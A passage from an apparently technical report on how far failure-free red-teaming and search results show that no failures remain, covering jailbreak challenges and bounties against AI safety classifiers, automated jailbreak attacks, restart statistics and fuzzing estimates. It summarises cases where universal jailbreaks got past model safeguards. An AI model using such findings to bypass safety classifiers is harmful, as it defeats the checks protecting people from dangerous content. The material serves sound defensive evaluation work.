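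No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required a similar level of detail, nobody got answers to more than six. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the search was failure-free only in the sense that it found no universal jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison objected to this choice of target at the time, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

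One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the apparent jailbreak to an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. They did not count it against the classifiers, which had worked. But the system as a whole failed, because it gave the user text that it should have blocked.

#### The public demonstration

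In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

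If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have produced a clean result, so it directly shows how a budget can run out before a search finds a failure. It does not strictly overturn the January result, because its questions were different and covered a narrower subject. Anthropic also points out that an automated grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. That feedback served as the score that a hill climb follows.

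The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and running it again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of them. Most affected participants resubmitted, so grading errors had at most a small effect on the results.

The two results are also less different than they look. If participants found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration, they would still find none in 28% of 4,720-hour tests. The January result may therefore have been partly luck.

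#### The successor systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions with paid red-teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. A universal jailbreak had to answer all eight in that much detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
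|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of the combined classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row describes a newer implementation of the 2025 system's design. Red-teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of its four universal jailbreaks.

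The third row shows the clearest reversal because both results concern the same system and the same definition of failure. Paid red-teamers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid search may have missed them because its budget ran out too early or because its moves could not reach them. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how much of the difference came from the experts' skill, effort or tools.

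The production version did best, with one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. But the numbers are too small to show that it is safer than the two-stage version. If every attempt on it had the same chance of success as an attempt on the two-stage version, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Since the two-stage version turned out to have universal jailbreaks, finding none in the production version was only weak evidence that none existed.

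Automated searches soon did better. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) reports the first public success of an automated attack against Anthropic's classifiers. The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested the same attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology questions. Between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier, and the attack reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

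One of those models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the production version was built to guard, though Anthropic may have changed the classifier since. The automated search in February made more than three times as many queries as the red-teamers had made attempts on the production version. The smaller number of attempts may partly explain the earlier miss, although a person's attempt isn't equivalent to a program's query.

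### Clean results from laboratories in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. HEAL Security reports that Anthropic said an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Two challenges came within days. The well-known red-teamer Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed the model's safety layers. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim of this kind, saying the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers. Separately, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning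 of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access to it for all users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not dispute that Amazon's method worked. It states that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the task was routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. A new classifier now blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

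The pre-launch result was therefore overturned only if a narrow bypass counts as a failure. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A technique scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to obtain. A technique that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0 regardless of the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level of the scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels.

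Outside testers have found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models before release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the model's system card, the institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

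OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, against earlier jailbreaks and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6.

Automated attackers can also find failures that people have missed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that an attacker model trained by OpenAI discovered a class of attack that the company's own team had never seen.

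Whether a search finds a failure also depends on the subject tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the researcher Xander Davies said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, where its developer had invested heavily in safeguards. Jailbreaking the same model on other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. A one-hour test confined to biology could easily have found no failures and missed the ones in other subjects.

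## Do random restarts bound the chance of a miss?

Testers usually restart a search that stops at a local optimum. Restarts reduce the chance of a miss, and a short formula gives the amount, but it requires the chance that a single run finds the failure, which testers rarely know. Many failure-free restarts show that this chance is small, but not that it is zero.

### The restart formula

Let p be the probability that one run ends in a failure. The run then misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the others, these probabilities multiply. The probability that r restarts all miss is therefore

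(1 − p)^r.

If each restart has probability p of finding a failure, the average number of restarts needed, N, is 1/p. The tester always makes one run and, with probability 1 − p, misses and has to start over, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N. For a 95% chance of success, the tester needs enough restarts, r, to bring (1 − p)^r, the chance that they all miss, down to 0.05. When p is small, that takes about 3/p restarts.

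In the row of twelve inputs described earlier, p is 5/12. Three restarts all miss about 20% of the time. Success takes 2.4 restarts on average, and six restarts give a better than 95% chance of it.

p is the total probability that the start distribution gives to the failure region's basin, which has five inputs in that example, although the region itself has only two. A tiny failure region can therefore be easy to find if the score leads up to it from far away. A large one can still be hard to find if the tester rarely starts near it.

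### Restarts in the twenty-switch example

In the twenty-switch example, the failure's basin contains 21 of the 1,048,576 settings. If a restart is equally likely to begin at any setting, its chance p of finding the failure is about 0.00002. A thousand restarts would then all miss it 98% of the time. Finding it takes about 50,000 restarts on average, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 149,600.

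A tester who drew settings at random without climbing would need about 3.14 million draws for the same 95% chance, because only one setting fails. Climbing needs far fewer starts but more work in total, because each climb takes about 220 scores. It would save work only if the ratio of the basin's size to the failure region's size were greater than the number of scores per climb, and here that ratio is only 21. If the score rose steadily towards all-off, every start would lead there and a single climb would be enough.

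The start distribution can matter more than the number of restarts. If the tester sets each switch at random but favours one position, p changes greatly even though the model, the failure and the search stay the same.

| Chance that each switch starts on | p | Restarts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 149,600 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 in 10 trillion | 3.5 trillion |

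If earlier successful attacks had most switches on, a tester might choose starts like those. This is a sensible way to find more failures of a known kind, but in this example it makes the all-off failure practically impossible to find.

The start distribution also matters in real searches. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, attacked image classifiers from two kinds of start. The usual method adds random noise to the image. To make the classifier's outputs vary more between starts, their method picks a random direction in the outputs and changes the image in two steps to move the outputs that way. On one robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the outputs at these starts were about 15 times further apart than at the usual ones.

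With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, the usual starts left the model with 46.06% accuracy and the more varied starts left it with 44.45%. A tuned version of the usual attack needed 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each to reach 44.51%. The varied starts did slightly better with 400 steps per image than the tuned attack did with 180,000.

With unlimited restarts, the start distribution matters less. György and Kocsis (2014) point out in *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* that uniformly random restarts are certain to approach the highest score of a continuous function as the number of runs goes to infinity. In the worst case, the restarts amount to random sampling. The guarantee sets no limit on how many runs are needed, and it requires starts that can fall anywhere. If neither the starts nor the moves can reach a failure, p is zero.

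György and Kocsis also propose giving more steps to the runs that look most likely to reach the top. They prove that the total number of scores needed grows at most with the square of the number a single climb from the best basin would need. But this result is asymptotic, and no method of dividing steps among local climbs can help until one starts in the right basin.

### The rule of three

A tester with a clean result can use the formula in reverse to estimate how large p could be. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of r misses in a row is at most e^(−pr). If p were 3/r or more, that chance would be at most e^(−3), which is just under 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/r, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 1,000 failure-free restarts, for example, the bound is 0.3%.

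The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that p is below the bound in a particular case. If p is actually 3/r or larger, testers who always quote 3/r after a clean result will do so wrongly at most one time in twenty.

The rule bounds how often this search, from these starts, would find a failure, not how likely a failure region is to exist. A clean result is consistent with a p of zero or one just below the bound. After 1,000 failure-free restarts in the twenty-switch example, the tester would correctly conclude that p is below 0.3%, even though the model has a failure.

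Without the failure in this example, 1,000 restarts are always failure-free. With it, they are failure-free 98% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps to tell the two models apart. How much evidence of safety the result provides depends on how likely failures with such small basins were before the search, which the restarts do not measure.

### A hundred thousand restarts on five images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran one of the largest restart experiments on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of five test images, they started a gradient attack from 100,000 random points within the permitted change and ran it from each point until the score levelled off.

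The final scores for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, but the local optima lay about as far apart as random points do. The attack seemed to have found many separate optima with nearly the same score. Because the runs ended in such different places, the missing mass (the total probability of outcomes not yet seen) may still have been large.

The rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 further restarts on any one of these images would reach an outlying score. That bound applies only to this attack with uniformly random starts. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher optima might exist, but conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find significantly better optima than this one did.

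The experiment is also weak evidence about other images. Even if the researchers had drawn the five at random, finding no exception among them would only show, at the same confidence level, that at most 45% of all images behave differently.

Restarts can find more failures even when their scores cluster. In the same paper, a 100-step attack reduced the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier to 91.8% with one run and 89.3% with 20 restarts. If an image is close to being misclassified, a slightly higher score may be enough to cause a failure.

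### A thousand restarts on a thousand images

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported 57.4% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered this only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an external evaluator, then attacked a subset of 1,000 test images with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which reduced the accuracy to 52.9%.

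Longer runs made little difference, but new starts helped. This suggests the original attack usually missed failures because it was stuck at local optima or on plateaus, not because its budget ran out.

The size of the drop is less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report accuracy without restarts on the same 1,000 images, and accuracy on a random subset of that size can easily differ from accuracy on the full test set by one or two percentage points. So the restarts probably caused most of the drop, but perhaps not all.

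This experiment covers many more images than Mądry's but supports a weaker bound for each. About 529 images survived all 1,000 restarts. For any one of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that another restart would succeed. But about one in twenty images with exactly that chance would survive all 1,000, so the bound probably does not hold for every surviving image.

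### What stronger attacks found later

Later attacks lowered the accuracy of these classifiers only slightly. In *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited other researchers to attack a digit classifier. Its accuracy was 92.52% under one 100-step run, 89.62% under 50 restarts and 88.00% under the best later attack, submitted in 2021. So a failure existed for at least 4.9% of the images where the single run found none, and for at least 1.8% of those where the 50 restarts found none.

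With more restarts, a gradient attack found almost every failure that any other published attack had found on this classifier. Tashiro and colleagues cite this attack, which was tuned, used 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.21%.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the set of attacks described earlier. It combines gradient attacks that use different scores with a random search that uses no gradient. On the full test set, it lowered the accuracy of the Hendrycks classifier from the reported 57.4% to 54.92%, and that of Mądry's CIFAR-10 classifier from 47.04% to 44.04%. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench still listed these as the best known results for both classifiers.

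AutoAttack's 54.92% is higher than the 52.9% from Mosbach's restarts, but the two tests used different sets of images. The gap is small enough that the choice of images could explain it, so we can't tell from these numbers which attack was stronger.

Other classifiers did much worse. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic classifiers, and AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The developers of the one exception had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. This is only one case, but it fits the other evidence that using many restarts makes a result more reliable when the search can reach the failures.

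### When a different search succeeds

Restarts help much less when the search is badly suited to the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, compared restarts of a gradient attack with FAB, a method for finding the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two labels as flat and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. It uses the direction of the gradient but not its size, so it can work where the gradient is very small.

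The table gives the remaining accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues. The attacker could change each pixel by a limited amount or, in the last row, change the whole image by a limited total distance.

| Classifier and limit | Gradient attack, 1 run | 10 restarts | 100 restarts | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
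| Digits, each pixel | 91.3% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Digits, total distance | 77.8% | 67.0% | 57.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% |

In the last row, 100 restarts of the gradient attack found no adversarial example for 289 of 500 images. For each of these 289, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that another restart would succeed. But FAB found adversarial examples for all but one of the 500 images, so the gradient attack missed one for at least 288 of the 289.

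Mądry and colleagues had reported that their digit classifier kept "quite good accuracy" at more than twice this total distance. They had trained it to resist attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. Under that limit, the gradient attack with 100 restarts did slightly better than FAB, so their conjecture about gradient attacks held up fairly well there.

The CIFAR-10 row shows that a tester cannot assume few failures are left when results level off. Going from one run to 100 restarts lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but a single run of FAB then lowered it by almost six points more. On the digits with a total-distance limit, accuracy was still falling quickly at 100 restarts, so the tester would at least have had a reason to continue.

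Some searches also gain little from new starts. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tests an attack that chooses its directions differently from the usual gradient attack. Five runs of 100 steps succeeded about as often as one run of 500 steps. The search seems to get its variety from the directions it takes rather than from its starting points.

### When restarts are not independent

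The formula assumes that runs are independent. In the image experiments, a computer drew each start separately, so this assumption was reasonable for a given image and classifier. Steps within a run depend on earlier steps, so 1,000 runs of 200 queries each count as 1,000 trials, not 200,000.

Restarts in language-model red-teaming often have more in common. A tester might write one prompt template, such as a role-play scenario, and have a program fill it in differently for each run. Suppose only one template in ten can trigger a particular failure, and each restart with such a template succeeds half the time. On average, a restart succeeds 5% of the time, so the formula gives a 0.6% chance that 100 restarts all miss. The actual chance depends on how many templates the tester draws.

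| Templates | Restarts per template | Chance that all 100 restarts miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 20 | 5 | 13% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6% |

100 failure-free restarts with one template show that p is probably below 3% for that template. But a tester who applied this bound to templates in general would be wrong, because the average p across templates is 5%, and they would get this misleading failure-free result 90% of the time.

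The same problem arises whenever runs share something that affects their chances of success. If P is each run's chance of success given the shared factor, the chance that all r runs miss is the average of (1 − P)^r over that factor. This is never smaller than (1 − average P)^r, because (1 − P)^r is convex in P. Using the average chance of success in the restart formula therefore makes the search look more reliable than it is.

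An attacker model can be such a shared factor. For example, Gemini Flash-Lite never reused login credentials in the penetration tests described earlier. A shared judge that misses a certain kind of failure has a similar effect.

Members of a human red team also share training and assumptions, and they tell one another what seems promising. A hundred attempts by one team may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred attempts by separate teams. In some cases, a tester may have to count the whole campaign as a single independent trial.

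Dependence can also help the search. A team that records its attempts can try something different each time, and the method in *Active Attacks* does this automatically. These searches may miss failures less often than the formula predicts. But the tester can't tell from the number of restarts alone whether the dependence helped or hurt, and also needs to know how the runs influenced one another and what they had in common.

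## Can a search's own record show how much it has not found?

A search's record can show roughly how often more runs of the same search would find something new. The rule of three uses only the number of failure-free restarts, while the methods in this section also use what each restart found. None of these methods can show that no failure exists, and they can be badly wrong when a search learns from its own results.

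### The chance that the next run is the best

Suppose a tester makes r independent runs of a search and then one more. Beforehand, each of the r + 1 runs has the same chance of ending with the highest harm score, because they all use the same start distribution and the same moves. At most one run can be the strict best, meaning that it scores higher than every other run. The r + 1 equal chances therefore add up to at most 1, and the chance that the last run is the strict best is at most

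1/(r + 1).

Ties make the chance smaller. If every run ends at the same optimum, for example, no run is the strict best.

*An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (De Amorim, 2026) proves this bound and shows how slowly improvements accumulate. Counting the first run as an improvement, the average number of improvements in r runs is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r. For 1,000 runs, that is about 7.5, and a tester would then need more than 1,700 further runs to expect another improvement.

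The bound doesn't require knowing p, the chance that a single run finds a failure. But it holds only on average over all the results the tester might get, including those where an early run already found the failure, and not for every record. If p is 50%, ten runs will occasionally all miss, and the next run will still have a 50% chance of success. The bound of 1/11 holds on average only because such a record is so rare.

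The same argument covers an attacker who makes m more runs of the tester's search. The strict best of all r + m runs is one of the attacker's with probability at most

m/(r + m).

For 1,000 runs by the tester and 10,000 by the attacker, the bound is 91%. The real risk can be nearly as high. If each run has a 0.024% chance of finding a failure, the tester's 1,000 runs all miss it 79% of the time, and the attacker's 10,000 runs find it at least once 91% of the time. The tester gets a clean result and the attacker succeeds in 72% of cases. To bring the bound down to 5%, the tester would have to make 19 times as many runs as the attacker.

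### Counting outcomes seen once

The record also shows how often each outcome occurred. Suppose 100 restarts of a search ended at seven different optima:

| Optimum | Restarts that ended there |
|---|---|
| A | 52 |
| B | 31 |
| C | 12 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 1 |
| F | 1 |
| G | 1 |

The missing mass here is the chance that the next restart ends somewhere new. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953, building on an idea he credited to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, known as singletons, divided by the number of runs. With three singletons in 100 restarts, the estimate is 3%.

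The reason is again symmetry. The restarts could have come in any order, so any of the 100 could have been last. Whichever came last would have found a new optimum only if none of the other 99 ended at the same one, which is true of three restarts. So 3% is a natural estimate of how often the last restart finds a new optimum.

The algebra gives the same result. If outcome i has probability p_i, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n runs is n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all outcomes and dividing by n gives

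Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1).

This is the average missing mass after n − 1 runs, because each outcome contributes its probability multiplied by the chance that it did not occur in n − 1 runs. The missing mass after n runs is slightly smaller, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. In any single record it can be too high or too low, especially with few runs.

### When to stop restarting

De Amorim combines these ideas into a rule for k-means++, an algorithm that sorts data into k groups of similar items. The algorithm is designed to minimise the squared distances between items and their group centres, but it often stops at a local optimum. Researchers usually restart it 10, 20 or 100 times and keep the best grouping, but they rarely justify the number. De Amorim cites a benchmark in which 100 restarts of the simpler k-means algorithm cut the share of wrong groups from about 15% to 6%. On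 some data sets, even many restarts may not be enough.

After each restart, the new rule calculates three bounds on the chance of an improvement:

1. The Good–Turing estimate, because an improvement must be a new outcome.
2. The symmetry bound, 1/r.
3. A bound based on how often the best result so far has recurred. If it recurs often, the next run is more likely to tie with it than to beat it.

De Amorim describes the third as an approximation, because it uses the same runs to pick the best result and to estimate how often that result occurs. The rule stops the search after at least six restarts, once the smallest of the three is at most half the chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the search always stops by the 40th restart, because 1/40 is 2.5%, half the tolerance.

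De Amorim tested the rule 200 times on each of 34 data sets and compared it with three older ones. Corominas's rule uses the restart formula to fix the number of restarts in advance, assuming a 1% chance of improvement per run. Hart's rule uses the number of runs that came close to the best result. Ohsaki and Yamakawa's rule weighs the possibility that all optima are known against the possibility that one is missing. The table gives medians at a tolerance of 5%, with the gap measured from the best result that any method found.

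| Rule | Restarts | Gap from the best known result |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | 7 | 0.061% |
| De Amorim | 32 | 0.002% |
| Corominas | 299 | about 0 |
| Ohsaki and Yamakawa | 1,000 (the limit) | about 0 |

The new rule gave nearly the best known results with about a tenth of Corominas's restarts. But the comparison could not reveal a better grouping that every method missed. The rule also reached its limit of 40 restarts on 14 data sets, so on the hardest data it worked much like a fixed number of restarts.

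The rule suits clustering better than red-teaming, because a grouping 0.002% worse than the best is still useful, but a red team needs to know about the rare run that ends somewhere very different. The rule also stops sooner when the best result recurs often, as it does when a local optimum has a very large basin. In the twenty-switch example, the rule would almost always stop after six restarts, and the chance of having found the failure by then is about one in 8,000.

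### Estimating the number of optima

Boender and Rinnooy Kan proposed a Bayesian rule in 1987 that estimates how many optima there are in total. If n searches have found w different optima, the estimate is

w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2).

A common choice is to stop when the estimated total number of optima is within 0.5 of the number found. With six optima found in 92 searches, the estimate is 6 × 91/84 = 6.5, so the search can stop.

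Toyoura and Kanayama (2020) considered the Bayesian stopping rule in *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species*, which develops a way to find where atoms and molecules can sit inside a crystal. They first tested their method on a mathematical function with six local minima. A random start leads to each of the two deepest minima about 35% of the time, to each of the next two 13% of the time, and to each of the last two 2% of the time. According to the paper, a third of random searches stopped by the rule would have missed at least one minimum.

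The formula helps to explain why, because it lets a search stop sooner when it has missed more. A search that has found all six has to continue to 92 runs, but one that has found five can stop after 67, and one that has found four can stop after 46.

The two minima that are hard to find are also the shallowest, so missing them would not matter to someone who wanted only the deepest one. A red team cannot assume that the inputs it misses are the least harmful, because the inputs with the highest harm scores may have the smallest basins.

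The rule is impractical when a landscape has many optima. By the formula, a search has to make at least 2w² + 3w + 2 runs before it can stop, which is about two million for 1,000 optima. Doicu, Zhao and Doicu (2020), in *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations*, rejected such rules partly for this reason. They were looking for arrangements of equal masses that would all fall towards their common centre if released from rest. They could not guarantee that they had found every arrangement, but they could check their lists independently, using an equation that a theorem shows any complete list must satisfy. Their lists satisfied it for up to 12 masses. An incomplete list could still satisfy the equation by chance, and red teams have no comparable equation for a model's failures.

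### Software fuzzing

Software testers have faced the same question on a much larger scale. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and checks for crashes. If it runs for a week and nothing crashes, the tester has to decide how strongly that result suggests there are no crashes left to find.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. The ecologist estimates how many species remain undiscovered, relying mostly on the species caught only once or twice. In fuzzing, each input is like a captured insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it crashes the program. If no input has caused a crash so far, a crash would be a new species. The chance that the next input crashes the program is therefore at most the missing mass, which is the probability that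 the next input belongs to an unseen species.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The record from the first day was as follows:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
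| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide. It was about 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours, even though new paths had become much rarer by then.

A missing mass of 8 in 10 million is tiny for a single input, but someone who ran the same fuzzer for another 124.8 million inputs could expect to find up to about 95 new paths, any of which might contain a crash.

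The estimated share of paths found comes from a formula for the total number of species:

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of species found in n samples, f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. For the 100 restarts in the earlier table, this gives about 11.5 optima, while the Bayesian formula gives 7.6. Both use the same record, so a tester should not put much trust in either total.

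Böhme's own example also shows large errors. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, still without a crash, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

Critics have objected to any such extrapolation. In 1992, the computer scientist John Rushby argued that an engineer can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave completely differently on a slightly different input. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that these estimates concern how often the fuzzer would produce new behaviour, not what happens on a particular untested input, so they don't assume continuity. Böhme accepts that it is easy to write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but argues that typical programs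 are not like that.

This is consistent with the earlier identical-answers argument. The estimate can be accurate both for a model that never fails and for one that fails on a single untested input, but it cannot be used to tell them apart.

### Searches that learn from their finds

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of each outcome stays the same throughout the search. Many fuzzers, including AFL, break this assumption by design. They keep any input that reaches new code and change it slightly to make more inputs, so each discovery makes related discoveries more likely. The resulting error in the estimate is called *adaptive bias*.

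In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo test, the inputs had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but coverage reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive sampling.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) find in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzers systematically and substantially understate the risk in adaptive ones. An engineer who relied on them might stop while the real risk was still far above the acceptable level. Reaching that level could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

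Dependence between outcomes can cause an error in the opposite direction. A single input may run through hundreds of pieces of code, so a tester who counts each piece as a separate outcome gets many singletons from one input. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one singleton. Three of the 100 did, so the new estimate is 3%.

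They compared the two methods on eight real programs, using a fuzzer that did not adapt. The new method's median error was about a fifth of the old one's. But both methods estimate the chance of reaching new code, which happens much more often than finding a new bug. On four programs with known bugs, the new method's estimates differed from the measured risk by an average of 39 to 348 times that risk, depending on the program. For the old method, the range was 124 to 3,557 times. These errors make a tester too cautious, which is safer than being overconfident but can make the bound too loose to be useful.

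The results for adaptive fuzzers were worse. One existing correction for adaptive bias gave estimates at least 100 times too low on all eight programs, while Lee and Böhme's own version gave estimates about 30 times too high on average. The two methods' estimates for the same campaigns differed by a factor of almost 100,000.

Another proposal is to wait until the fuzzer finds little new code. Some researchers have suggested that this point comes when the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice. From then on, the number reached once should be at least as large as the number still undiscovered. The proof covers only the case where all the pieces are equally likely to be reached. The bound can fail if one piece is far rarer than the rest, because the fuzzer may reach all the others many times and still miss that one.

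In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this proposal, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They intend to compare adaptive and non-adaptive fuzzers on real programs, and to check the estimates on artificial programs where they know how much code is reachable. They note that earlier evaluations found that estimators tended to underestimate reachable code. The plan contains no results.

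### From test inputs to users

A fuzzer's estimate describes the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may be very unlike the ones people use. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to users instead. If a trial version of the software records which defects each user encounters, dividing the number of defects encountered exactly once by the number of encounters estimates the chance that the next user will encounter an undiscovered defect.

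They call this an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% after 25 encounters, and the true value averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual samples. After 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%.

The method needs automatic records of real use. People usually report a defect only once, however many users encounter it, so a list of bug reports omits the counts that the estimate depends on. The records must also include users who encountered no defect, or the result will describe only those who did. Each estimate applies to one version of the software, so developers need a new sample after they repair a defect.

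### Applying the estimates to language models

It is unclear whether any red team has applied these estimates to a language model. The evidence above comes from clustering, mathematical functions and conventional software, and none of it measures how accurate the estimates would be for searches over prompts.

A red team would first have to sort its outcomes into classes. Fuzzing tools do this automatically by recording paths through the code, but a language model's replies have no natural classes, and the team's choice of classes can determine the estimate. The GPT-4o-mini attacker described earlier took 98 different paths in 100 penetration tests. At least 96 paths must have occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is at least 96%. If the tester records only whether each test fully exploited the target, the two outcomes occurred 56 and 44 times, so the estimate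 is zero.

Classes based on the type of harm and the method of attack might be more useful, but a judge would have to assign them and might put a new kind of failure in a familiar class. Böhme makes a similar point about fuzzing, where statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability that the testing tools can detect.

The estimate is also zero whenever no outcome has occurred exactly once. If a model refuses every request, there is only one outcome, and the estimate is zero whether the search has recorded ten refusals or ten million. Lee and Böhme avoid this by counting one singleton when there are none. After 1,000 restarts, that gives an estimate of 0.1%, close to the symmetry bound. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence.

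A small missing mass can still contain a catastrophic failure, because the estimate measures how likely new outcomes are, not how harmful they are. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their method treats a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch alike. If the missing mass is 0.1% and consists entirely of one dangerous failure, an attacker who runs the same search 10,000 more times will almost certainly find it.

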